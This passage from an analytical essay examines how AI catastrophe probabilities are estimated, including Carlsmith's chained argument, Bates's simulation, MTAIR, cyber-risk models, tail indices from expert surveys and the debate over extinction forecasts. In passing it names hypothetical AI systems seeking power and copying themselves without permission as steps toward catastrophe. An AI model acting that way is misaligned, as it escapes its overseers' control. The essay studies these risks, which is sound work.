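where each p is the probability of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's first estimates multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

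Carlsmith points out that the result may depend on the number of steps. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything would give six nearly certain steps a combined probability of only 53%. He also treats his product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

A forecaster who gives 50% for a step may be confident of that figure, or may think the right figure is either 10% or 90%. A distribution for each step distinguishes these cases and shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. It also lets the forecaster specify whether a high value for one step makes a high value for the next more likely.

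### Bates's survey and simulation

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives each step a distribution. It estimates the probability that, once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better), an out-of-control AGI will permanently disempower humanity. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert. The table shows the average answers, each conditional on the steps above it.

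| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first than misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows to permanent disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
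| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a random answer to each of the six questions, possibly from different respondents, and multiplied the answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations.

About half of the simulated products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table. One very low answer makes a product tiny, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% doesn't raise the product.

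Bates concludes that the spread of the risk matters at least as much as its central estimate. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case, and research to find out which is true could be very valuable.

### The mean and the median of a product

The 1.6% approximates the geometric mean of the odds from 5,000 simulations, expressed as a probability. Calculating it exactly requires converting each simulated probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Bates's computer could not take that root, so Bates used an approximation and considered it close enough. The ordinary mean of the same simulated probabilities was 9.65%.

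For two uncertain steps, the mean of the product is

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] · E[p₂] + cov(p₁, p₂),

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities are high or low together. If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is just the product of the means, however uncertain each step is. The median usually falls as uncertainty grows. Lowering a step from 50% to 10% divides the product by five, but raising it to 90% multiplies the product by only 1.8.

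The next table applies this to six steps that average 50% each. (Its 1.6% matches Bates's headline by coincidence.)

| What the forecaster believes about the six steps | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Each is 10% or 90%, independently of the others | 1.6% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| All six are 10%, or all six are 90% | 27% | anywhere from 0.0001% to 53% | 0.07% |

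In the second row, the product is below 1% in 89% of cases. All six steps are at 90% in only one case in 64, but that case accounts for more than half of the mean.

Bates's figures follow the formula. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds. With arithmetic means instead, the probabilities of the six steps multiply to 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated mean of 9.65%. Adding uncertainty therefore barely changed the mean.

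Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. For answers of 50% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 91%. Averaging odds therefore raises the estimate for a step when some answers are close to 100%, but it lowers the average of the final products because many of them are close to zero.

#### Which average answers the question

When the risk of a catastrophe is uncertain, the probability that it happens is the mean of the distribution over that risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. The chance that the event happens is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3%. An insurer who charged $3 for each $100 of cover would pay out about $25 on average.

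The 1.6% also conflicts with the simulation that produced it. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for combining separate forecasts of one event. If every forecaster learns the same new fact, averaging before they update gives the same result as averaging afterwards. But Bates's 5,000 products are combinations of answers from 42 people, not separate forecasts by people with different information.

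The median and lower percentiles did matter to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, because they were estimating the probability that there are no other civilisations, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. A large average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that probability if the average comes from a few scenarios with many civilisations.

#### What the spread represents

Bates considers the headline figure less important than the distribution, so the case for planning around two kinds of world could survive a change in the average. But that case also depends on the spread of survey answers describing real possibilities, which the survey can't establish. The survey doesn't distinguish between two people who both answer 50%, one because the outcome depends on events that nobody can predict, and the other because they think the technical problem is either easy or nearly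 impossible. Research could tell the second person which it is, but would do little for the first.

The lower part of the distribution also depends on a few respondents. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Dependence between the steps

In the last row of the six-step table, the mean rises from 1.6% to 27% although every step still averages 50%. The 27% is the average of 0.9⁶ (53%) and 0.1⁶ (one in a million). Partial dependence raises the mean less. If there is a 20% chance that the six steps are all high or all low together, and an 80% chance that they are independent, the mean is 6.6%.

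Several steps in Carlsmith's argument are probably statistically dependent because they share a common cause. If it is very hard to control what advanced AI systems aim for, safe systems are harder to build, the systems in use are more likely to seek power, and people are less likely to stop them.

A forecaster can allow for this without modelling any distributions, by updating on each step before estimating the next. In the example with all six at 10% or all six at 90%, the first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, that is evidence for the high case, so the second step should get 82%. The remaining four get 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and the product is again 27%. Someone with these beliefs would be wrong to answer 50% for all six. Updating this way is hard in practice because people must imagine a world in which several events they consider unlikely have already happened, and then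 revise their other beliefs about it.

Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to dependence. The simulation mixes answers from different people, so it loses any tendency for one person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Bates later multiplied each respondent's own six answers, which gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation. Missing answers explain some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects dependence between each respondent's answers.

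The geometric mean of odds changed much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%, and Bates did not consider the difference large enough to undermine the analysis. However, that average is a poor test of whether the relationship between the steps matters. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the geometric mean of the probabilities doesn't depend on how the steps are related. It is 0.07% in both uncertain rows of the table, although the arithmetic mean is 17 times higher in one than in the other. The geometric mean of odds behaves almost the same way when the probabilities are small.

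Consistent pessimism may reflect temperament rather than a real link between the steps. Even then, an analyst who wants to represent the respondents' views should keep each person's answers together. If one person gives 10% for every step and another gives 90%, sampling each step separately would mix their answers in 97% of the simulated paths, even though neither person believes that some steps are likely and others unlikely.

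### The MTAIR model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model uses estimates from reviewers whom the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked to assess the argument. For each step, it fits their answers with a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds is normally distributed.

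The result is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over probabilities. In one version, the median probability for the whole path is about 1%, and there is a 10% chance that an expert's figure exceeds 15%. The project presents this distribution as the variation in expert opinion, but it reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. The model also treats the steps as independent, although the project acknowledges that they probably aren't. Like Bates's simulation, the model therefore describes invented experts who may be pessimistic about one step and optimistic about the next.

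The project also started from Carlsmith's 5% and gradually widened the distribution for every step. The median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. The project concludes that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion when the question is how likely a catastrophe is.

The small drop in the mean came from holding each step's median fixed instead of its mean. A logit-normal distribution with a median of 95% and a standard deviation of 2 in the log-odds has a mean of about 87%, so widening it around that median lowers the estimate.

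The project slightly overstates its case when it says that uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose each of six independent steps has a 90% chance of being 55% and a 10% chance of being 5%. Each step still averages 50%, but the median product is 2.8%, higher than the 1.6% without uncertainty. The median fell in the MTAIR and Bates models because their distributions had enough probability at low values.

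#### Six failures or six successes

Carlsmith's path requires six things to go wrong. Other writers, such as the AI researcher Nate Soares, think catastrophe is likely unless several things go right. Suppose survival needs six independent successes, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean risk is then 98.4% and the median risk is 99.9%. Widening the distributions now raises the median risk instead of lowering it.

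Restating each of Carlsmith's steps in the negative wouldn't have this effect, since it would describe the same path. The two structures differ because a single failure in the chain prevents disaster in one, while a single missing success causes it in the other. The MTAIR project recommends being uncertain about the structure itself and comparing models of both kinds. An analyst could combine the structures as a weighted mixture, as with scenarios of economic growth, and the weights would probably affect the result far more than the width of any one step's distribution.

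### Cyber-risk models from 2025

More recent models apply the same approach to less extreme harm, for which some data exist. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity, because they consider AI's future effects too uncertain for single numbers. They fit a distribution to each set of answers and draw from it many times in a Monte Carlo simulation. The output is an exceedance probability, such as the chance that yearly cyber damage exceeds a given amount.

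Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for different cyberattacks. Each one calculates the yearly damage from four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success, like Carlsmith's probability, comes from a sequence of steps. The other three factors have no fixed upper limit, and experts' estimates of how AI would change them varied much more.

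For these factors, the analyst's choice of distribution strongly affects the mean. Suppose an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles for damage are a factor of 100 apart and the analyst fits a lognormal distribution. The mean is then 2.7 times the median and 19 times the most likely value. The product of three independent factors, each with that much uncertainty, has a mean 19 times its median. Using the expert's most likely value as the mean in a simulation would greatly understate expected damage.

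The cyber models improve on Bates's method by drawing all the factors from one expert's distributions at a time and then combining the experts' results as a mixture, so a consistently pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout. This leaves open how the factors depend on each other within one expert's view. For example, more capable AI might increase the number of attackers and their chance of success together, which would fatten the tail of total damage.

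The models' inputs are weaker than their structure. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects in a structured survey. For the other eight, the researchers used language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated probabilities were close to the human ones, but the simulated increases in the other factors were often smaller. The simulated estimates also had less uncertainty, especially for more capable AI, and this would tend to make the tail too thin. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns more generally that poor input distributions make the results of Monte Carlo methods poor.

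Another option is to use broad probability bands instead of exact distributions. As the methodology paper describes it, a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and co-authors multiplies the bands for the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. The bands make the imprecision obvious, but multiplying them compounds it. If each of three bands covers a factor of ten, their product covers a factor of 1,000.

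### Fat tails from a critical threshold

The models above treat catastrophe as a single outcome that either happens or doesn't. In two papers, Perrier considers how the size of the harm could come to have a fat-tailed distribution. The first paper is a mathematical argument and the second is a simulation with invented inputs, so neither measures the harm from real AI systems.

In the threshold paper, a control parameter c fluctuates at random. It might stand for the computing power given to a system or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss while c is below a critical value c*. Above c*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. The tail of the loss depends on which of two cases applies beyond the threshold.

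In one case, the loss is largest just above the threshold and grows without limit as c approaches it:

loss = (c − c*)^(−q).

A loss above y then requires c to fall within y^(−1/q) of the threshold. If c is spread fairly evenly in that region, the probability of such a loss is proportional to that distance, and the loss has a tail index of 1/q. When q is 1, a loss ten times larger requires c to be ten times closer to the threshold, which is a tenth as likely. The tail index is then 1 and the mean loss is infinite, even if c has a normal distribution.

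Perrier's theorem describes this case incorrectly. In the theorem, the loss exceeds a very high level exactly when c is above a certain point, which moves down towards the threshold as the level rises. The probability of exceeding a level would then rise with the level, towards the probability of crossing the threshold, when it should fall towards zero. To produce the power law, the condition should be that c lies between the threshold and that point. The case is also hard to match to AI, because it implies that a system far beyond the threshold does less harm than one just past it.

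In the other case, the loss grows as the parameter moves further beyond the threshold:

loss = (c − c*)^q.

This is easier to imagine, but the tail now depends on the distribution of c. If c has a power-law tail with index a, the loss has a power-law tail with index a/q. If c is normal, crossing the threshold can still explain a sudden jump in harm, but the loss has no power-law tail. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean of c, the distance beyond it is measured in standard deviations, and q is 2. A loss above 4 is then about 110 times rarer than a loss above 1, and a loss above 16 is more than 100,000 times rarer still. Under a power law, the two factors would be equal. The paper describes the tail in this case as close to a Pareto, which is true only if c already has a suitable tail.

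### Failures that spread between stages

Perrier's other paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, simulates a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. It compares the business without AI, with AI in the warehouse only, and with AI at every stage.

One version links the stages with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. Each stage keeps its own distribution, and the copula determines how often bad results at different stages coincide. Another version uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a fixed probability for each move. The table compares using no AI with using AI at every stage, in the paper's arbitrary units of cost or time.

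| Simulation | Mean | Level exceeded 5% of the time | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula version, AI improves the mean and the level exceeded 5% of the time but makes the worst cases worse on average. A company that monitored only the first two figures would miss this last change. In the Markov version, AI makes all three worse. The two versions give different results for ordinary performance because their assumptions differ, and there are no data to choose between them.

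Perrier also assumes the heavier tail, by building rare Pareto delays into the AI warehouse. The forecasting stage is meant to produce extreme errors too, but these come from a lognormal with a mean of about 3.7, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The errors meant to be extreme are therefore usually smaller than the ordinary ones.

The choice of copula can matter as much as the choice of distribution for each stage. Perrier uses a Gaussian copula, which links the stages as if they came from a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, a failure at one stage that is severe enough to occur only once in 100 runs has a 13% chance of coinciding with an equally rare failure at another. For failures seen once in 10,000 runs, the chance falls to 2.3%. Under a Student-t copula with 3 degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance levels off near 31% as failures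 become more extreme. If one faulty AI model runs all three stages, the Student-t copula is probably more realistic, because the conditions that cause the worst failure at one stage are likely to affect the others too.

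## Tail shapes implied by expert catastrophe forecasts

Surveys about AI catastrophe rarely include direct questions about tails. But if forecasters give probabilities for both a small AI disaster and an enormous one, an analyst can calculate how fast the probability falls between the two sizes and compare that rate with the tails of wars and epidemics.

### The panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI. The ninth wave, on catastrophic risk, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

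Experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

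Another question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold. This is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives experts' figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without naming a scenario.

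Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the tail should be thinner than one extrapolated from the record of small disasters.

### From two probabilities to a tail index

A probability of at least one event can't exceed 100%, however common the events are, so the analyst first converts it into an expected number of events. If events occur independently at a steady rate, a probability P corresponds to an expected number

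λ = −ln(1 − P).

The 62% chance of a smaller event becomes 0.97 expected events by 2050, and the 2% chance of a catastrophe becomes 0.0202. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the 50 deaths in the other question. If a power law connects the two sizes, its tail index is

α = ln(0.97/0.0202) / ln(16,000,000) = 0.23.

| Catastrophe forecast for 2050 | Catastrophes per event of at least 50 deaths | Tail index |
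|---|---|---|
| 1% (slow progress) | 1 in 96 | 0.28 |
| 2% (no scenario named) | 1 in 48 | 0.23 |
| 5% (rapid progress) | 1 in 19 | 0.18 |

These are extremely fat tails. With an index of 0.23, a disaster ten times larger is only 1.7 times rarer. The published indices for deaths in wars are 0.4 and 0.8, and the lowest published estimate for epidemics is 0.34. If AI disasters had the same 62% chance of at least 50 deaths but the epidemic index of 0.34, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be about 0.3%. It would be 0.13% with the war index of 0.4, 1 in 600,000 with the war index of 0.8, and about 1 in 13 billion with the index of 1.4 estimated for terrorist attacks.

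The comparison extrapolates several of the historical indices, which researchers fitted only to much larger events. The index for epidemics, for example, describes only those that killed more than about 33,000 people. Even so, the experts' 2% is about six times the highest of these extrapolations.

### Weaknesses in the calculation

The panel's question about smaller events had no scenario attached, while the catastrophe forecasts in the first table assume slow or rapid progress. Rapid progress would presumably make smaller events more likely too. If experts raised their forecast for smaller events from 62% to 90% under rapid progress, the index for that scenario would be 0.23 instead of 0.18.

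An event that causes $100 billion in damage also counts as a smaller event, even if nobody dies. If half of the expected events met only the damage test, the index would fall from 0.23 to 0.19. Doubling or halving either expected number moves the index by only 0.04, because the two event sizes are so far apart.

The catastrophe question covers all deaths from AI-related causes over five years. Many separate events could together cause 800 million deaths, but the power law treats the total as one event.

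As in the growth survey, the medians come from separate questions and may not match any one person's views. Someone who answered 62% and 0.1% would have an index of 0.41, and someone who answered 30% and 2% would have one of 0.17. The institute could calculate an index for each respondent, as it did for AI's share of all catastrophic risk, where the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

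The assumption of a steady rate could matter more than any of these. If experts see a 62% chance of a world with about ten smaller events by 2050 and a 38% chance of a world with none, the expected number of events is 6.2 instead of 0.97, and the index rises to 0.35. However, the experts' answers about timing fit a steady rate better. At about 4% a year, an event that comes by 2050 has a 51% chance of coming by the end of 2035 and a 32% chance of coming by the end of 2031. The experts gave 50% and 25%. In a world with ten events spread evenly over the period, the first would probably come within two years.

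### One process or two

The experts may have two kinds of event in mind rather than a single fat tail. Many probably think of ordinary AI accidents, which rarely kill thousands, separately from something like a loss of control or an engineered pandemic, which could kill hundreds of millions. The table compares three forecasts that all give a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths by 2050. The mixed forecast combines accidents, with a tail index of 0.8, and a separate process with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

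| Deaths in one event | Single power law, index 0.23 | Accidents plus a separate catastrophe | Accidents only, index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 38% | 10% | 8% |
| At least 1 million | 9% | 2% | 0.04% |
| At least 800 million | 2% | 2% | 1 in 600,000 |

The single power law and the mixed forecast give the same probabilities at both ends but differ by a factor of roughly four in between. Two survey answers aren't enough to distinguish them, but a third, about an event with a million deaths, would be. An expert who gives 2% for both a million deaths and 800 million has a separate catastrophe in mind.

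Older forecasts also fit a single power law poorly. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. Those figures give an index of 0.75 between a tenth of humanity and all of it. An index of 0.23 would have put the chance of extinction at 1.2%. The difference may partly reflect the population limit, since forecasters may expect some people to survive almost any catastrophe.

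### The MIT Delphi study

Another large survey gives much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

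The study covered 24 types of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

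| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The confidence intervals measure sampling error in the panel's average, not uncertainty about the outcome. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm.

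#### Combining the 24 risks

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

Using the table's five higher figures and 5% for each of the remaining six risks raises this to 93%. But Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

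Correlation between the risks could make the total much lower. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI is hard to control and that, if so, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, but otherwise none does. Each risk still has a 10% probability overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 25%. The lowest total consistent with the survey is 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk.

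The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition could cause either by leading developers to release unsafe systems. Several experts may therefore have had the same disaster in mind when they rated different risks.

#### The effect of a wider definition

The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophic harm is much lower than the panel's. Its definition includes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and less tangible outcomes such as a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

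The tail index determines how much of this gap the lower death toll can explain. Starting from the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 1 million gives these results:

- With an index of 0.23, as the panel's own answers imply, the probability rises to 1.4%.
- With an index of 0.4, it rises to 4%.
- With an index of 0.8, it rises to 47%.

A tail index of about 0.66 would produce the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The panel's answers imply a much lower index, so for its members the death toll explains only a small part of the gap.

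Financial and social harms probably explain more of it. The panel's catastrophe question counts only deaths, while the Delphi question also counts money lost over five years, so many small losses could add up to a catastrophe. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Under slow AI progress, the panel's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, which would bring the total above $100 billion by 2029. Not all of these losses would involve AI, but they show how ordinary fraud could reach the study's highest level without any single disaster.

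The choice of summary statistic also matters, because the Delphi study reports averages and the panel reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%. Asking experts to divide 100 points among five boxes may also encourage them to put at least a few in the top one. Even when the Delphi experts were asked to assume cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, no risk fell below 5%.

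These differences make it hard to estimate a tail index from the Delphi results. The harm levels don't form a clean numerical scale. A $50 billion loss, for example, falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The researchers also acknowledge that the examples for each level may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

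### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several sizes of harm provides much more information about the tail than one who answers two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a project that asks AI models for such forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. They forecast harms of different severity over different periods, and estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

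The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford reports that the project includes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasting accuracy. Its questions cover disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. In September 2026, the models' forecast probability of AI causing a disaster of the largest size was less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Their forecast for a disaster of that size from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%.

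When a forecaster gives probabilities for several event sizes, a tail index can be calculated between each size and the next. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, 3% for at least 1 million and 2% for at least 800 million. The index is 0.17 between the lower two sizes and 0.06 between the upper two. A single power law would have the same index throughout, so the drop shows that this forecaster gives the largest events more probability than a power law fitted to the lower two sizes would. Asking the forecaster to explain the extra probability would then be more useful than fitting a smoother curve.

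AI forecasters can answer hundreds of such questions without tiring, but their answers may not be reliable for this purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, however, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Most models have probably learned from published estimates of AI risk, so agreement among them, or between them and human experts, is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

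### Testing a tail with smaller harms

Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by waiting for the outcome. Harford suggests that people might learn something about the larger risks from smaller, observable losses. The panel's numbers illustrate how this could work.

At a rate of 4% a year, events with at least 50 deaths are too rare to test a forecast quickly, so a forecaster would need to extend the curve down to smaller events. Events with at least one death would occur about once a decade if the index were 0.23 and about nine times a decade if it were 0.8. If several AI-driven events a year each killed at least one person, the single power law with an index of 0.23 would not hold for small events.

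The sizes of those events also provide a test of the index. About 12 of every 20 fatal events would kill at least ten people if the index were 0.23, but only about three would if it were 0.8. If three of the first 20 killed that many, the evidence would favour 0.8 over 0.23 by more than 3,000 to 1. It might take two decades for 20 fatal events to occur, but records of financial losses could accumulate much faster.

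Such a result wouldn't necessarily lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. In the mixed forecast described earlier, accidents have an index of 0.8 and a separate process has a 2% chance of killing 800 million people. That forecast already predicts about three large events out of 20, so observing them would leave the 2% unchanged. Data on small harms can test the top of the tail only if the same causes produce both small harms and catastrophes. A better test of the separate process would look for its early stages, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission.

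Another option is to check forecasters' accuracy on other questions and trust the catastrophe forecasts of those who do best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't show which group to believe when they disagree about catastrophes.

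### Stating very small probabilities

The tail index calculated from a survey also depends on how people express very small chances. An expert who believes AI accidents have an index of 0.8, and expects no separate catastrophe, should answer 0.00017% for a catastrophe by 2050. If the expert enters 1% to mean "very unlikely", the calculated index falls to 0.28, almost the same as the panel's result under slow progress. Rounding could therefore explain part of the panel's fat tail.

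The median expert did go below 1%, though, answering 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress. Combining this with a 16% chance of a smaller event by 2031 (25% of 62%) gives an index of 0.32, which is still below the published values for wars and epidemics. Rounding up to 1% therefore can't fully explain the low index.

A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an overview of the 2022 tournament, asked whether forecasters who gave an extinction risk of zero had rounded down a tiny number or chosen the nearest option on a form. The reader thought an astronomically low forecast would be acceptable but an exact zero would be a bad sign, because nobody can be infinitely confident.

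How analysts treat answers of 0% can change a group's result. Suppose four forecasters give 0%, 0.01%, 1% and 5%. The average is 1.5% and the median is 0.5%, but the geometric mean is zero. Replacing the zero with 0.001% makes the geometric mean 0.08%, and replacing it with 0.00001% makes it 0.03%, while the average and the median hardly change. A survey can reduce the problem by letting people enter answers such as "1 in 10 million" and asking them to compare the event with others whose frequency is known. But the comparison might influence their answers, as the historical data may have done in the survey about growth.

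### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Extinction forecasts received unusual public attention in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades. By comparison, the panel's median expert gives only a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050.

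In response to the growing use of such numbers, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They warn that policymakers may mistake extinction estimates for the results of a tested method. They have no objection to probabilities in general, and Narayanan advises the expert panel.

They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

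- Induction uses the frequency of similar past events. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and different choices of records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, no past events are similar enough.
- Deduction uses a reliable model of how the event would happen. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because it involves only physical processes. There is no comparable theory of how people would build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
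- Subjective estimation uses the forecaster's own judgement, which may be no more than a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a speculative probability is not a good enough reason to restrict the open release of AI models. Such a restriction would hurt the companies and researchers who use those models, and governments owe the public an explanation when a policy places a heavy burden on people, especially if some bear more of it than others.

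In this section's calculations, tail indices from past disasters give probabilities of catastrophe between about 0.3% and 1 in 13 billion, so the experts' 2% is unlikely to come from simple extrapolation. It probably rests largely on beliefs about new mechanisms. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) lists several groups of events that a forecaster could use instead, including the extinction of other species and other threats that people have thought could end humanity. But it also gives reasons to doubt these comparisons. For example, biological causes of extinction may differ from AI-related ones.

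The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by The Irish Times, argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", although she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. In one example, she compares their 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 with a 30.5% estimate from nine other forecasters. The higher estimate is for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, so part of the difference comes from the questions. Disagreement shows that some forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that the true risk is low.

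Two readers of the original essay raised further objections at AI Snake Oil, where it first appeared. Aryeh Englander argues that uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and he asks why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as zero, but it doesn't answer the demand for a public justification, and that demand could still rule out very costly measures.

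Malcolm Sharpe raises a different problem, which affects high and low estimates alike. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, but a single probability of extinction already accounts for the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. If everyone were certain that a space agency would deflect a dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a mistake. A forecaster can leave human action out of an asteroid forecast but not an AI forecast, because people build AI systems, and companies make them more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

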